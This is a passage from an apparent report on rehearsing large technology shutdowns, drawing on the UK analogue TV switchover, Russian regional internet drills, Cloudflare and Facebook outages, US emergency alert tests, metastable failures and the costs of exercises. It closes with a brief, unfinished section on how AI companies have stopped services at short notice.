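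On 17 October 2007 the Whitehaven area lost one analogue channel, BBC Two, and the rest followed four weeks later. The first stage worked like a long soft test. Anyone who lost BBC Two had a month to buy a box, and could use it straight away because the first digital channels started on the same day. According to DVB's *Report on Whitehaven ASO published*, Digital UK, the company coordinating the national switch, judged the result a success but recommended a shorter gap between the two stages. It also found that tenants and landlords needed to communicate better, which matters in blocks of flats with a shared aerial.

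Copeland also tested a scheme that gave older and disabled people help with their equipment. Far fewer people used it than the government had forecast, perhaps partly because some had to pay £40. Britain's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, calculated in *Preparations for Digital Switchover* (2008) that the scheme would need about £250 million less than its £603 million budget if the whole country behaved like Copeland. But the auditors warned that Copeland, with about one in a thousand of the country's households, might not be typical, and they recommended reviewing the budget after more regions had switched.

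That option is the main advantage of switching regions in turn. A country with one trial region has to guess which results were local, whereas results from a second and third region can confirm or correct those from the first. Engineers, call-centre staff and installers can move on from one region to the next. The disadvantage is that regions depend on each other's timetables. The auditors found no slack left in the schedule for the transmitter serving three million households around Granada, the north-west's television region, and rushing to finish it on time could have delayed work elsewhere.

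### Russia's regional internet tests

The Russian government has tested disconnecting regions from the global internet, but much less openly. Under a 2019 law, internet providers must route their traffic through equipment that the regulator, Roskomnadzor, controls remotely. Human Rights Watch's *Disrupted, Throttled, and Blocked* (2025) counts at least seven drills since December 2019. The law requires officials to publish a schedule each year, but they have published neither a schedule nor the results. The providers cannot control the tests or see how they work.

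In December 2024 a drill disrupted internet access in Dagestan, Chechnya and Ingushetia in the North Caucasus. The Record's *Russia disrupts internet access in multiple regions to test 'sovereign internet'* (2024) reports that NetBlocks, an independent group that monitors connections, measured a disruption of almost 24 hours in Dagestan. People lost access to YouTube, Google, WhatsApp and Telegram. Most virtual private networks, which people use to get round blocks, also failed, but a few kept working, according to TechSpot (2024).

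Some Russian services failed too, and some people could not order a taxi through the Russian company Yandex. Roskomnadzor's stated aim was to check whether important services would survive interference from abroad. Either the taxi app had a hidden dependence on foreign systems or the blocking had hit the wrong target. Both findings would be useful, but outsiders cannot tell whether officials acted on them.

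The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, thought that Roskomnadzor had deliberately chosen Muslim-majority regions with a recent history of unrest, to prepare for cutting off services there. If so, the regions suited that purpose, but testing them reveals little about how banks or hospitals in Moscow would manage.

Outside measurements can show when connections failed and for how long, but not why. Global Voices' *Shutting down the net* (2025) treats large outages on 14 and 15 January 2025 as another demonstration of the Russian government's power. Human Rights Watch interviewed a specialist who attributed the 14 January outage to an update to Roskomnadzor's equipment. Phokeer, in *How Isolated is the Russian Internet?*, found little evidence to confirm or explain earlier reports that Russia had tried to disconnect itself.

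Regional shutdowns have since become common. Pedler (2026), in *Map shows scale of Russia's growing internet crackdown*, reports that the company Amnezia recorded 80 disruptions in 36 regions between 15 September and 20 October 2026, some in several regions at once. Amnezia has an interest in the subject because it sells a way around the blocks, but FREE Network's *Towards a Russian Internet?* (2026) also found a sharp rise since 2022 in three separate datasets. Officials have often justified regional shutdowns as protection against drones. A government can use the same equipment to rehearse cutting off a region and to actually do it, which is a good reason to require advance notice and published results for any official shutdown drill.

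### Choosing a region

A regional test is good at finding faults that are common in households everywhere, and it gives the help desk real callers. If one home in a thousand has a particular problem, a region with 14,000 dependent homes should contain about 14 cases. If the rate is one in 100,000, the chance of seeing at least one case is about 13%.

Faults in shared equipment are easier to miss because a region contains few pieces of it. If 15% of stations lose coverage, independently of one another, a region with five stations has about a 44% chance of containing no affected stations. Wilmington's organisers could easily have chosen a city without the fault that produced the most calls. Three small regions in different parts of the country are a better test for such faults than one large one.

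Organisers can avoid some of Wilmington's other weaknesses by listing in advance what might make a region unusual, including how many people depend on the technology, the age of the equipment and how much help is available. They should include at least one region that did not volunteer, or one where they expect trouble. They should also give each region only as much help as they could give every region, except where someone's safety is at risk. Wilmington's extra staff helped its residents but made the trial less informative for the rest of the country.

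## Failures that appear only at full scale

Trying a shutdown in several regions, one at a time, improves the chance of catching a fault that only some regions have, but it does not reveal failures that occur only when all regions shut down together. For example, each of ten towns might manage a day without a technology because the other nine are still using it. Those trials would not show whether services would break down if all ten stopped at once.

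It is useful to sort these failures by cause, because each cause needs a different check. A single outage often involves several of them.

| Cause | Why a partial test passes | What happens at full scale |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowed outside help | Areas still running lend staff or capacity | Every area needs help and none can give it |
| Shared dependency outside the test boundary | The thing that every area relies on stays on | It goes off too, and areas that seemed independent fail together |
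| Loss of recovery tools | Engineers use tools that run on the rest of the system | The tools are off, along with the equipment they would repair |
| Simultaneous restart | One area rejoins a stable system | Every area draws power, data and staff at once |
| Self-sustaining overload | The extra load is too small to tip the system over | The overload continues after its cause has gone |

### Ten regions that lend to one another

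Suppose a country has ten regions. With the technology off, each needs 100 units of work a day to keep essential services going but has enough staff for only 80. A region whose technology is still running can lend 10 units a day to others.

If organisers switch off *k* regions at once, those regions are short of 20*k* units, and the regions still running can lend 10(10 − *k*) units. Services hold up as long as 20*k* is no more than 10(10 − *k*), so organisers can switch off at most three regions at once.

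| Regions off | Shortage | Help available | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 90 | Passes, 70 to spare |
| 2 | 40 | 80 | Passes, 40 to spare |
| 3 | 60 | 70 | Passes, 10 to spare |
| 4 | 80 | 60 | Fails, 20 short |
| 10 | 200 | 0 | Fails, 200 short |

If a country tests its ten regions one at a time, all ten will pass, because the other regions can each lend the tested region about two units with little effect on their own work. In a nationwide shutdown, no region would have units to spare, and a fifth of the essential work would go undone in every region.

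In the lending example, the tenth test adds almost nothing to the first because every test repeats the same situation, with one region off and nine helping. In Wilmington, by contrast, the most common faults were in household equipment and transmitters, so testing each further region could have revealed more of them.

More generous lending doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose there are *n* regions, each short of *s* units when switched off and able to lend *h* units when running. Loans can cover the shortfall only if the number of regions switched off, *k*, is no more than *nh*/(*s* + *h*). Doubling the loans to 20 units would let five regions switch off safely instead of three. Larger partial tests would then pass, but a nationwide shutdown would be just as bad as before, because no region would be left to lend. To get through one, each region has to find the missing 20 units itself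 or do less work.

Organisers who bar outside help would find the shortfall in the first test, when the region completes only 80 of its 100 units. Organisers who allow help can still detect the problem early if they measure how much each test uses. A test of one region uses 22% of the available help, a test of two uses 50% and a test of three uses 86%. Real help would probably run out sooner than in the example, since staff arrive late or have the wrong skills.

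### The building Cloudflare had never switched off

Cloudflare, which carries and protects internet traffic for other organisations' websites, had tested the loss of its data centres before one failed. Customers change their settings through its control plane, which ran mainly in three data centres around Hillsboro, Oregon. The three continuously copied data to one another so that any two could keep running without the third.

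*Post mortem on the Cloudflare Control Plane and Analytics Outage* (Prince, 2023), written by the company's chief executive, reports that engineers had tested taking each of the two smaller sites offline, and then both together. At the largest site, PDX-04, they had turned off only the machines in the high-availability cluster, the servers meant to survive the loss of a site, and never the whole building.

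On 2 November 2023 Cloudflare's PDX-04 data centre lost power. Some services in the cluster stopped because they relied on Kafka, which passes messages between services, and ClickHouse, an analytics database, both of which ran only in PDX-04. In the earlier test, both had presumably kept running in the part of the building that stayed on. Some newer products had never joined the cluster because Cloudflare did not require it. Websites stayed up, but many customers could not reliably change their settings for about six hours, until engineers had most of the control plane running at backup sites in Europe.

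The outage also exposed problems with recovery:

- The building's batteries should have lasted about ten minutes but began failing after four.
- Employees of Flexential, which runs the building, told Cloudflare that the generators needed restarting by hand, that the door access system had no battery backup, and that the only technician on the night shift had been in the job for a week. Prince notes that Flexential had not confirmed this.
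- When power returned, Flexential found that Cloudflare's circuit breakers were faulty and that it had too few spares.
- When the European sites came up, requests that had been failing for hours arrived together and overwhelmed them. Engineers had to limit the number they accepted.
- Restarting the building meant rebuilding the servers that manage the others, which took three hours, and then thousands more at ten minutes to two hours each. Some had to wait for others.

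Nobody can say whether the breakers were already faulty before the outage. If they were, engineers could have found them by cutting and restoring power to Cloudflare's equipment in an ordinary test.

Cloudflare moved all engineers doing non-critical work onto reliability and promised to test the loss of each entire data centre. A cut test in February 2024 found a flaw in the Portland system for sending customers their logs, but a backup in Amsterdam took over and customers noticed nothing. On 26 March the same building lost power again. *Major data center power failure (again)* (Prince, Graham-Cumming and Hartman, 2024) reports that the main control services were working normally seven minutes later without anyone intervening. Restarting the building took about 10 hours, compared with about 72 in November. The analytics service did go down, as engineers expected, because they had not finished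 moving it.

Two outages at the same building with a test in between are rare. The improvement was large, but the test was responsible for only part of it. Engineers had also spent nearly five months on repairs and adding servers, and moving the databases had taken more than a year. The test mainly checked whether the repairs worked and found one that didn't. Cloudflare also wrote both accounts itself.

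The March outage is also weak evidence about losing all three Oregon sites at once. Cloudflare's fallback for that is to move the control plane to Europe, and its account of the February test does not describe rehearsing that move.

### Facebook loses its network and its repair tools

On 4 October 2021 Facebook and its other services disappeared from the internet for about six hours (Richard (2022), in *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously*, gives the duration). The company's backbone, the private network that links its data centres around the world, had gone down. Facebook published an explanation the next day:

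1. During routine maintenance, an engineer's command that was supposed to measure the backbone's spare capacity disconnected all of it. A checking program should have blocked the command, but it had a bug.
2. Smaller facilities, which tell the rest of the internet where to find Facebook, lost contact with the data centres. Each was programmed to treat this as a sign that its own connection was faulty and to stop advertising itself.
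3. All of them stopped together, so nobody could find Facebook's servers, although the machines that give out the addresses were still running.
4. Engineers could not reach the data centres remotely because the normal network and the separate emergency one were both down. Many of the internal tools they used to investigate outages had also stopped working.
5. Facebook sent people to the data centres, where strict security slowed them down. The equipment was designed to be difficult to change even for somebody standing in front of it.

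The rule in step 2 is sensible when one facility has a fault, because users go to another. A test that disconnected a single facility would have confirmed that the rule worked. The rule became harmful only when every facility applied it at once. Other automatic safety rules could fail in the same way if they assume that the rest of the system is healthy.

Facebook had long run "storm" drills that took a service, a data centre or a whole region offline. It had never simulated losing its backbone, so the drills could not have shown engineers what happened in October. The drills did help with the restart. Individual data centres were using tens of megawatts less power than usual, and restoring all the traffic at once could have damaged electrical systems or caused new crashes. Engineers knew from the drills how to bring the load back gradually, and the services returned without another system-wide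 failure.

Facebook judged that its regional shutdown drills helped it restart after the outage, but there is no similar outage without drills to compare it with. The judgement is plausible because restarting one region after another uses much the same skills as restarting all of them. The drills gave engineers less practice in finding the fault, since they could use their normal tools during a regional test.

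### A national alert that Alaska could not rehearse

The US Emergency Alert System has to deliver a message from the president to every broadcaster in the country at once. A nationwide shutdown order would be hard to deliver for the same reason.

FEMA sends the alert through a shared telephone conference line to a few dozen radio stations and other entry points. Local stations listen to them and rebroadcast the alert, and most other broadcasters and cable operators listen to the local stations. Each state has a plan that lists which sources each station and cable operator should monitor.

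Until 2010, nobody had tested the whole alert chain with the live presidential code. Stations tested their own equipment weekly and monthly, and FEMA tested its connection to the entry stations. The FCC's *Strengthening the Emergency Alert System (EAS)* (2013) points out that none of these checks tested the system from top to bottom.

FEMA then held two live tests in Alaska, in January 2010 and January 2011. *The Emergency Alert System* (Centeno, 2011), by FEMA's project manager, describes what went wrong. In the first test, FEMA sent the wrong code for the organisation issuing the alert, and the state's main cable operator did not broadcast it. Some equipment repeated the message in a loop. Several local stations were listening to only one source, so when it failed, they and the stations listening to them missed the alert. FEMA and the broadcasters corrected many of these faults, and the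 share of about 119 monitored stations that aired the alert rose from about 65% to 81%.

The first national test followed on 9 November 2011, and broadcasters and cable operators had to file reports on it. According to the Government Accountability Office's *Emergency Alerting* (2013), 82% of those that reported had received the alert, but only 61% had passed it on. These figures may be too high, because almost four in ten broadcasters and cable operators had still not filed a report more than a year later.

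Alaska's 81% was close to the national average, although the Alaska figure is for stations that aired the alert and the national figure is for those that received it. Some states had far lower rates than Alaska's result suggested. Only 6% of broadcasters and cable operators in Oregon received the alert, and 12% in New Mexico.

A test in one state clearly could not have revealed one of the faults, which spread from a single entry station to the rest of the country. Equipment at that station sent the message back to FEMA, which then transmitted the copy to all the other entry stations on top of the original. Many broadcasters received garbled sound or a second set of alert tones, and some equipment stopped the message when it detected the duplicate.

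Most of the other faults were local, and people could have found them without a national test:

- Three of the 63 entry stations could not broadcast the alert, which caused most of the failures in New Mexico, Alabama and American Samoa. Testing each station separately with the live code could have found this.
- Half of the state plans on the FCC's website dated from 2009 or earlier, and three of the plans were from the 1990s. Someone only had to read them.
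- Some equipment rejected the alert because it carried the location code for Washington, D.C. The Alaska tests had already revealed problems with this code, and manufacturers had not fixed them all.
- Organisers shortened the test from three minutes to 30 seconds, and one operator's equipment could not rebroadcast anything shorter than 75 seconds. A real presidential message would probably have lasted longer.

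Several of these problems combined in Oregon. Portland had no entry station, so much of the state relied on a public radio station that received the alert by satellite. That station got poor sound and duplicate tones because of the feedback from elsewhere, and its equipment then rejected the location code.

The national test therefore served partly to find failures that appear only at full scale, but it was also an expensive way to check every state. Tests in several more states would have caught many of the local faults more cheaply. FEMA fixed the three entry stations and changed its equipment to stop the feedback, but more than a year after the test GAO found little progress on the other problems.

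### Overloads that outlast their cause

Some overloads continue after their cause has gone. Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021), in *Metastable failures in distributed systems*, called these metastable failures and offered a common explanation for computer outages that had looked unrelated. The system can settle into either a working or an overloaded state, and a large enough shock moves it from the first to the second.

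Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, give a small example. A server can handle ten requests a second, and customers' programs normally send five. If a program gets no answer within five seconds, it tries again, up to five times. Waiting requests join a queue with room for 150. The overload then develops as follows:

1. For ten minutes, programs send 15 requests a second, and the queue fills up.
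2. A request that joins a full queue waits about 15 seconds, so the program that sent it has already given up by the time the server answers.
3. Each program sends its request again, up to five more times. Five new requests a second can now become as many as 30.
4. The surge ends, but the server still receives more than it can handle. It spends its time on requests that nobody is waiting for, and the queue stays full.

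The longer queue caused the failure in this case. With room for only 35 requests, the longest wait would be 3.5 seconds, so programs would get their answers within the five-second limit. In the simulation, the server recovered with this shorter queue.

A small test would have missed the problem. If programs sent 12 requests a second for ten seconds, about 20 would build up in the queue, and the server would clear them in around four seconds once the surge ended. Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, found that whether a system fails this way depends on how close it already is to its limit and on the size and length of the shock. A brief regional switch-off can therefore be too small and too short to trigger the failure.

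Full restarts are a particular risk because they can overload databases. Many websites keep recent answers in a cache, a fast temporary store, so that most requests never reach the database. Huang and colleagues describe a database that can handle 300 requests a second. With a cache that answers 90% of requests, the website can serve 3,000 a second. After a complete shutdown the cache may be empty, and the database could face all 3,000. If requests time out before their answers reach the cache, it stays empty and the overload continues.

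Metastable failures have caused some of the largest outages on the internet. Huang and colleagues studied 22 cases at 11 organisations and concluded that at least four of 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services over a decade were metastable failures. Most of the 22 lasted hours, and one lasted more than three days. Repeated requests kept the overload going in over half the cases, and engineers often had to turn requests away to end it. The study used public reports of serious incidents, some with little detail, so it shows that these failures contribute to large outages but not how often they happen.

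Researchers disagree about how to define the problem. Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, argue that overload is a symptom of the problem rather than its cause. In their account, each part of the system responds sensibly to a shock, but its response disturbs the other parts. For example, a customer reasonably retries a lost request and a server reasonably answers every request, but together these responses keep the queue full. The paper suggests that the server should answer new requests before retries, which in its model can prevent the failure without turning customers away. It also describes a large gaming company where the number of active servers kept rising and falling. Both this account and the overload account imply that testing each part separately is not enough for a shutdown rehearsal.

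The problem also occurs outside computing. Brooker (2021) praised the original paper but thought it overstated its novelty, since control engineers, health researchers and others already knew of similar failures. A telephone helpline during a shutdown could fail in the same way if people who can't get through keep redialling.

Metastable failures also make live exercises more dangerous. If organisers switch off enough to trigger one, switching everything back on may not end the disruption. Before the exercise begins, organisers need a tested way to turn some requests away and the authority to use it.

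Isaacs and colleagues propose first using quick methods to find the settings most likely to make a system fail. A mathematical model of the queue gives rough answers in seconds, so engineers can try thousands of settings. A simulation takes minutes, and an imitation of the service running on real equipment takes hours. Each slower method is closer to reality and can be used to correct the faster ones. For instance, the imitation service produced a 20% higher share of repeated requests than the simulation, and the team had not yet worked out why. Engineers then stress-test the real system only at the settings they have identified. Operators told the team that being able to trigger even one such failure on demand was valuable.

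### What partial tests can do

Organisers can find many of these faults without switching everything off if they make a small test resemble a full shutdown in the ways that matter.

Organisers can bar outside help. As in the hospital drills, someone should stand by to protect people at risk, and organisers should count each intervention as a failure of the fallback. Recording outside help instead of barring it is safer, but it captures only the help that people notice. At Fort McCoy, a list of borrowed generators would have missed the electricity that staff relied on at home.

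Full-live exercises can remove remote services as well as local ones. Cloudflare's engineers had tested by turning off the machines they thought were important, so the ones whose importance they had missed stayed on. Cutting everything behind one physical switch or network connection is safer than working from a list of dependencies, which contains only those that somebody knows about. The cut should include the tools that engineers use to diagnose faults, the phone system they would use to call each other, and the door locks.

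Meta (2022) describes BellJar, software the company built to run its infrastructure programs under worst-case conditions and find out which other services they need in order to recover. A talk at @Scale, an engineering conference, explains that the test environments block nearly all of Meta's supporting services, so engineers can learn what it takes to bring each system back during a widespread outage without causing one. In June 2026, @Scale published an account of how engineers corrected a dependency that ran the wrong way between the programs that schedule work on Meta's servers and a service called Zelos. Meta also makes its teams practise recovery with BellJar regularly, because real outages are too rare for engineers to become familiar with the tools.

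Organisers can restart everything inside the boundary together, from cold, with the day's backlog waiting. This would produce a figure like Cloudflare's rebuild time and show the order in which machines have to start. Restarting one machine at a time would not reveal the competition for power, data and staff. Organisers can also imitate the surge from regions that are still running by replaying recorded requests, or by leaving traffic unchanged and temporarily reducing the number of servers. In Isaacs and colleagues' example, cutting the server's capacity to a third for ten minutes should fill the queue just as tripling the normal load would.

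A test can also cover one part of the system nationwide without involving the rest. FEMA could send the live code to every entry station at once and ask them not to broadcast it. During the national test, Alaska's station received and recorded the alert without broadcasting it, because officials were keeping the state's channels clear during a severe storm. Testing every entry station this way might have exposed the feedback that spoiled the sound, but it would not have checked the local stations further down the chain.

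Some dependencies are too central to remove even briefly. Facebook could have tested the loss of its backbone only by disconnecting its data centres from one another, which is what caused its October 2021 outage. Afterwards, it planned to look for ways to simulate that loss instead.

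## Realism, cost, disruption and failures found, side by side

Switching everything off is rarely practical, so an organisation rehearsing a large shutdown usually has to combine formats. To do that, it needs to know what each format costs, whom it disrupts and which faults it can find. In the table below, one unit of disruption is a one-day halt of the technology across a whole country.

| | Tabletop | Simulated | Partial-live | Full-live |
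|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is real | What people say they would decide | Staff work, and any equipment the players use | The outage, inside a limited boundary | The outage, for everything inside the boundary |
| Direct cost | About $4,000 of players' time for one RAND run | $1.1 million for a national command-post exercise, $13.1 million with rescue crews in the field | Rarely published, and low if the shutdown coincides with maintenance | $250,000 to $500,000 for a military base in 2019 |
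| Disruption to others | Almost none | Small, mostly from staff leaving their usual work | 0.025 units for 5% of the country and half a working day | 1 unit for the whole country and one day |
| Risk of harm | None directly | Somebody may act on a practice message | Real, but people can turn to areas still running | Highest, especially if the restart fails |
| Failures it can find | Disputed authority, contradictory plans, missing contacts | Slow or lost messages, overloaded phones, confusion between agencies | Unknown faults in equipment and local dependencies | Links between buildings or services, and competition for the same staff and supplies |
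| Failures it cannot find | Mistakes that everyone in the room shares | Faults missing from both the script and the replica | Failures that need a larger shutdown | Failures that start outside the boundary or take longer than the exercise |

The harm row has no figures because accounts of exercises generally describe single mishaps rather than counting injuries across many exercises. Costs are better documented, but the figures come from very different events.

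### What exercises cost

TOPOFF 3, the American terrorism exercise of 2005, offers a rare chance to compare costs, because one government office paid for several formats in the same programme. The DHS Office of Inspector General published the office's spending, including these items:

| Part of the programme | Cost |
|---|---|
| Three-day game on long-term recovery | $355,911 |
| Command-post exercise for federal agencies | $1,131,067 |
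| Simulated television news channel | $2,494,740 |
| Full-scale exercise with rescue crews | $13,088,416 |
| Whole programme, including items not listed here | $21,487,631 |

The game is the closest of these to a tabletop. The full-scale exercise cost about 37 times as much as the game, although it switched nothing off. Discussion-based exercises also vary in cost, and a seminar on public affairs cost twice as much as the game.

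The news channel alone cost as much as five to ten of the military's base blackouts. The blackout figures may leave out losses to residents and units, and a base is much smaller than two states. Even so, a live exercise can be fairly cheap for its organisers. They don't have to pay to imitate the outside world, as they would in a large simulation, and other people bear much of the cost.

The $21.5 million total is well above the $16 million that Relias Media reported, but it is incomplete. Connecticut spent about $1 million in federal grants on the exercise, plus 15,000 hours of staff time worth roughly another $1 million. New Jersey spent about $1.4 million in grants and $450,000 on salaries. FEMA put its own costs at about $500,000. These bring the total to about $26 million, or $2,600 for each of the 10,000 participants. The inspectors asked at least five federal agencies for estimates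 and received two, although 27 agencies took part.

Airports hold staged emergencies for much less. According to the US National Academies' *Tabletop and Full-Scale Emergency Exercises for General Aviation* (2016), an airport that serves larger passenger aircraft must hold a full-scale exercise every three years and a tabletop exercise in each of the two years between. Boise's airport budgeted $25,000 for its most recent full-scale exercise, according to the National Academies' *Case Examples*. The trade magazine Airport Improvement reported that Orlando's four-hour exercise cost $100,000 and had more than 1,200 participants, but 600 of them were volunteers playing victims.

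Denver's airport budgeted $255,000 for a year that included two full-scale exercises and a major functional one, with $230,000 of it for its own staff. The other agencies mostly paid for their own people and equipment. Denver expanded its exercise programme partly because a faulty control sensor stopped the train that carries passengers through the airport. Nobody was in danger, but the airport could not move passengers until staff found a workaround. Its managers advise other airports to repair a known fault and train people before holding an exercise on it, because doing so often makes the exercise unnecessary.

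Which format is cheapest also depends on how often an organisation repeats the exercise. Farra and colleagues, cited in *Evaluating Whether Nonimmersion Virtual Reality Simulation Training Improves Nursing Competency*, found that a live drill cost $229.79 per person. Virtual reality training cost $327.78 per person in the first year, but the average fell to $115.43 after three years as more people used the software. Such comparisons are uncommon, and only three of the 34 articles covered by *Virtual reality in simulation-based emergency skills training* gave detailed costs. These comparisons also measure the cost of training a person, which is a poor guide to the cost of finding an unknown fault.

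Staff time is often the largest unrecorded cost of an exercise. *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness* describes 12 exercises in Asia, the Middle East and Africa that averaged 47 participants and 9.75 hours. That is roughly 460 hours of participants' time per exercise, or about $69,000 at the $150 an hour used earlier for tabletops. An organisation can make this estimate before choosing a format.

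### Estimating the disruption

For a live exercise, the organisers also need to estimate the work that other people will lose:

lost output = output per hour that depends on the technology × share of that output inside the test boundary × hours × fraction that the fallback does not replace

Suppose a technology supports $100 million of output per working hour, and the fallback replaces 60% of it. Switching the technology off nationwide for an eight-hour day would cost $100 million × 1 × 8 × 0.4, or $320 million. Switching off 5% of it for four hours would cost $100 million × 0.05 × 4 × 0.4, or $8 million.

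The smaller exercise costs one-fortieth as much as the national one. This ratio doesn't depend on the $100 million or the 60%, as long as both are the same in the two exercises. Organisers who cannot agree on what the technology is worth can therefore still compare the costs of two boundaries.

But the fallback will often work better in the small exercise because regions that are still running can help, as in the ten-region example. A regional test would then appear to cost almost nothing, and multiplying that figure by ten would badly underestimate the cost of a national halt.

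Each interruption also wastes some time regardless of its length. If restarting takes an extra hour, one eight-hour test loses nine hours of work, while eight one-hour tests lose sixteen. Very long outages can become more expensive per hour as stocks run out and staff tire. The formula also leaves out pain, fear and danger, so organisers have to judge those separately. For example, a drill could reduce a hospital ward's output very little while putting a patient at serious risk.

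### Why estimates of lost output differ

The hardest number to find is the output that depends on the technology. Economists have tried to estimate it for electricity in several ways, often expressing the answer as the value of lost load, which is the loss for each unit of electricity not supplied:

- Some divide an industry's output by the electricity it uses. This is quick and covers the whole economy, but assumes that work stops completely and that nobody catches up later.
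- Surveys ask customers what an outage would cost them, or what they would pay to avoid it. They can distinguish a winter evening from a summer morning, but the people answering may never have been through a long outage.
- Spending on generators and batteries shows what some firms will pay for protection. Households that cannot afford a generator hardly appear in these figures, however much an outage would hurt them.
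- Studies of real blackouts count lost sales, spoiled goods and insurance claims. When a storm caused the blackout, researchers also have to separate its damage from the effects of losing power.

These methods can give very different loss estimates for the same outage. Suppose a factory makes $10,000 of goods an hour and loses power for four hours. An estimate based on output per unit of electricity would be $40,000. The manager might say $15,000 in a survey, because staff can make up most of the work on Saturday for overtime pay. If the power fails without warning and ruins a batch in the ovens, the true loss could be $60,000.

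Estimates for internet outages vary even more, because it is harder to say which work depends on the internet. A simple method multiplies a country's daily output by the share produced by digital industries. If a country produces $10 billion a day and digital industries account for 5% of it, the estimated loss is $500 million a day. Another analyst might count every business that takes orders or payments online. If those businesses produce 40% of output and could replace half of it by phone and cash, the estimate would be $2 billion a day. Some estimates also include suppliers' losses, while others subtract purchases that customers only postpone.

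A planned exercise will usually cost less than an accidental outage of the same length, because people can charge batteries and move appointments beforehand. Organisers who use a figure from a real blackout will probably overestimate the cost of an announced test. Organisers can improve the estimate by asking a sample of firms, straight after a small test, how much work the firms lost and how much they later recovered.

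### How thin the comparisons are

Researchers know much less about what the formats find than about what they cost. *What is The Value of Health Emergency Preparedness Exercises?* (Skryabina, Reedy and colleagues, 2017), the broadest review, covered 86 studies, three-quarters of them American. After an exercise, organisations most often reported gaps in their plans and a chance to share lessons. Few studies looked at long-term effects on people's work or on the response to a real emergency.

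*Benefits of low-fidelity simulations like Emergo Train System (ETS) for healthcare providers* (2024), by Ratwatte, Skryabina and colleagues, comes closer to comparing formats. In an Emergo exercise, staff work under realistic time pressure, moving paper patients and magnetic symbols around whiteboards that represent hospital departments. For almost a decade, British hospitals could use one to meet their duty to hold a live exercise. Since 2016 they have had to take part in a live exercise every three years or find another way to comply.

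The review covered 36 studies, six of them on Emergo-type exercises and the rest on live drills, functional exercises and full-scale exercises. In these studies, "live" mostly means real staff treating actors. The scenarios were mass casualties, terrorism, disease outbreaks and rescues, and none involved a technology shutdown.

Whiteboard exercises, like the more elaborate ones, revealed gaps in plans and shortages of resources, and led hospitals to change their plans. Some physical problems, such as contaminated patients wandering into clean parts of a hospital, appeared only in exercises with real movement. Those exercises also brought new risks. In one live drill, staff had trouble telling actors from real patients, which could have endangered people who needed treatment.

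A less certain difference is that none of the six Emergo studies reported findings about command and coordination, while 11 of the 30 studies of other formats did. Whiteboards may be bad at showing who is in charge. But if those 11 studies had been scattered at random among all 36, there would be about a 9% chance that none of them was an Emergo study. Ratwatte and colleagues did not assess the quality of the studies, and the exercises differed in scenario and in how many organisations took part, so an apparent difference between formats could easily have another cause.

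Other reviews find the evidence similarly weak:

- Chambers, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, found only 15 studies that met their criteria, most of them on tabletops. Only six gave enough information to satisfy more than half of the quality checks.
- Beerens and Tehler (2016), in *Scoping the field of disaster exercise evaluation*, surveyed how researchers evaluate exercises, and called for a more vigorous scientific debate about how to do it.
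- *Systematic review on the current state of disaster preparation Simulation Exercises (SimEx)* concludes that too little research exists to tell whether any way of assessing an exercise is better than another.

*A Conceptual Framework to Measure Systems’ Performance during Emergency Preparedness Exercises* points out that large emergencies are also too rare for the usual statistical methods. Researchers cannot easily observe enough pandemics, for example, to compare countries that held tabletops with those that held simulations.

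Shutdowns of everyday technology would be easier to study. For example, a hospital group with 40 similar wards could randomly assign 20 to a tabletop on working without electronic records and 20 to a one-hour live drill. Six months later, all 40 could do the same live drill while observers count the faults. If the tabletop wards did just as well, the group could avoid a lot of disruption. Until somebody runs such a trial, the last two rows of the comparison table rest mostly on reasoning and individual cases.

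### What a clean result proves

A single successful live exercise is very weak evidence that a shutdown procedure is reliable. If the procedure fails in a proportion *p* of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of *n* passes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which that run of passes would have had only a 5% chance. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). When *n* is more than about 20, this is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

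| Independent passes, no failures | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

To show that a procedure fails less than 5% of the time, an organisation needs 59 passes in a row. If one attempt fails, it needs 93 attempts in total. An airport that relied only on its compulsory full-scale exercises would take about 175 years to complete 59.

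Whole shutdowns are therefore too rare to prove reliable by counting successes, but organisers can test some of the parts often enough. Once a week, at a random time, they could phone whoever is on duty to order a shutdown, reaching 59 calls in just over a year. They could also restart a replica of the system every night. Passing both tests would rule out frequent failures in each part, but it would not show that the order and the restart work together in a real shutdown.

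The passes also have to be independent and come from the same system. Fifty-nine calls to the same manager on Tuesday mornings reveal little about the night shift. Earlier passes count for less after a major software update, which may introduce a new fault, or after a repair following a failure. Organisers can treat the old results as a reason for optimism, but they shouldn't add new passes to the old total.

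A failure is much more informative than a pass. If one wing of a hospital goes dark during an exercise, its backup supply does not work, and nobody needs to repeat the test 58 times to establish that. Live exercises are therefore much better at finding faults than at proving that none remain.

### Why small passes do not add up to a large one

The calculation applies only to further attempts of the same kind. If organisers switch off one region 59 times without trouble, they can be fairly confident about switching off one region again. But the calculation puts no limit on how often switching off the whole country would fail, because they have never tried it.

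Organisers can use small tests to predict the result of a large one, but the prediction depends on their model of how the regions affect one another. Their estimate of when borrowed help will run out may be right, but they cannot check it by passing more tests of the same size. A test with three regions off is more useful than another with one region off, because it can show whether the amount of borrowed help grows as the model predicts.

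Passing a small exercise is evidence against faults that don't depend on scale. If a transport company with 1,000 depots checks 59 at random and the ticket machines switch off properly in all of them, the company can be 95% confident that machines would fail to switch off in fewer than 5% of its depots. In a full shutdown, though, machines could still keep running in dozens of depots.

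## How AI services have been stopped so far

AI companies have already stopped services and projects at short notice, in effect running unplanned live tests. In June 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, withdrew its two newest models worldwide within hours of a government order. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, paused parts of its training and testing in August and September. Most of the evidence comes from the companies and press reports, and nobody had set targets for the stops beforehand.

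### Levels at which AI can be stopped

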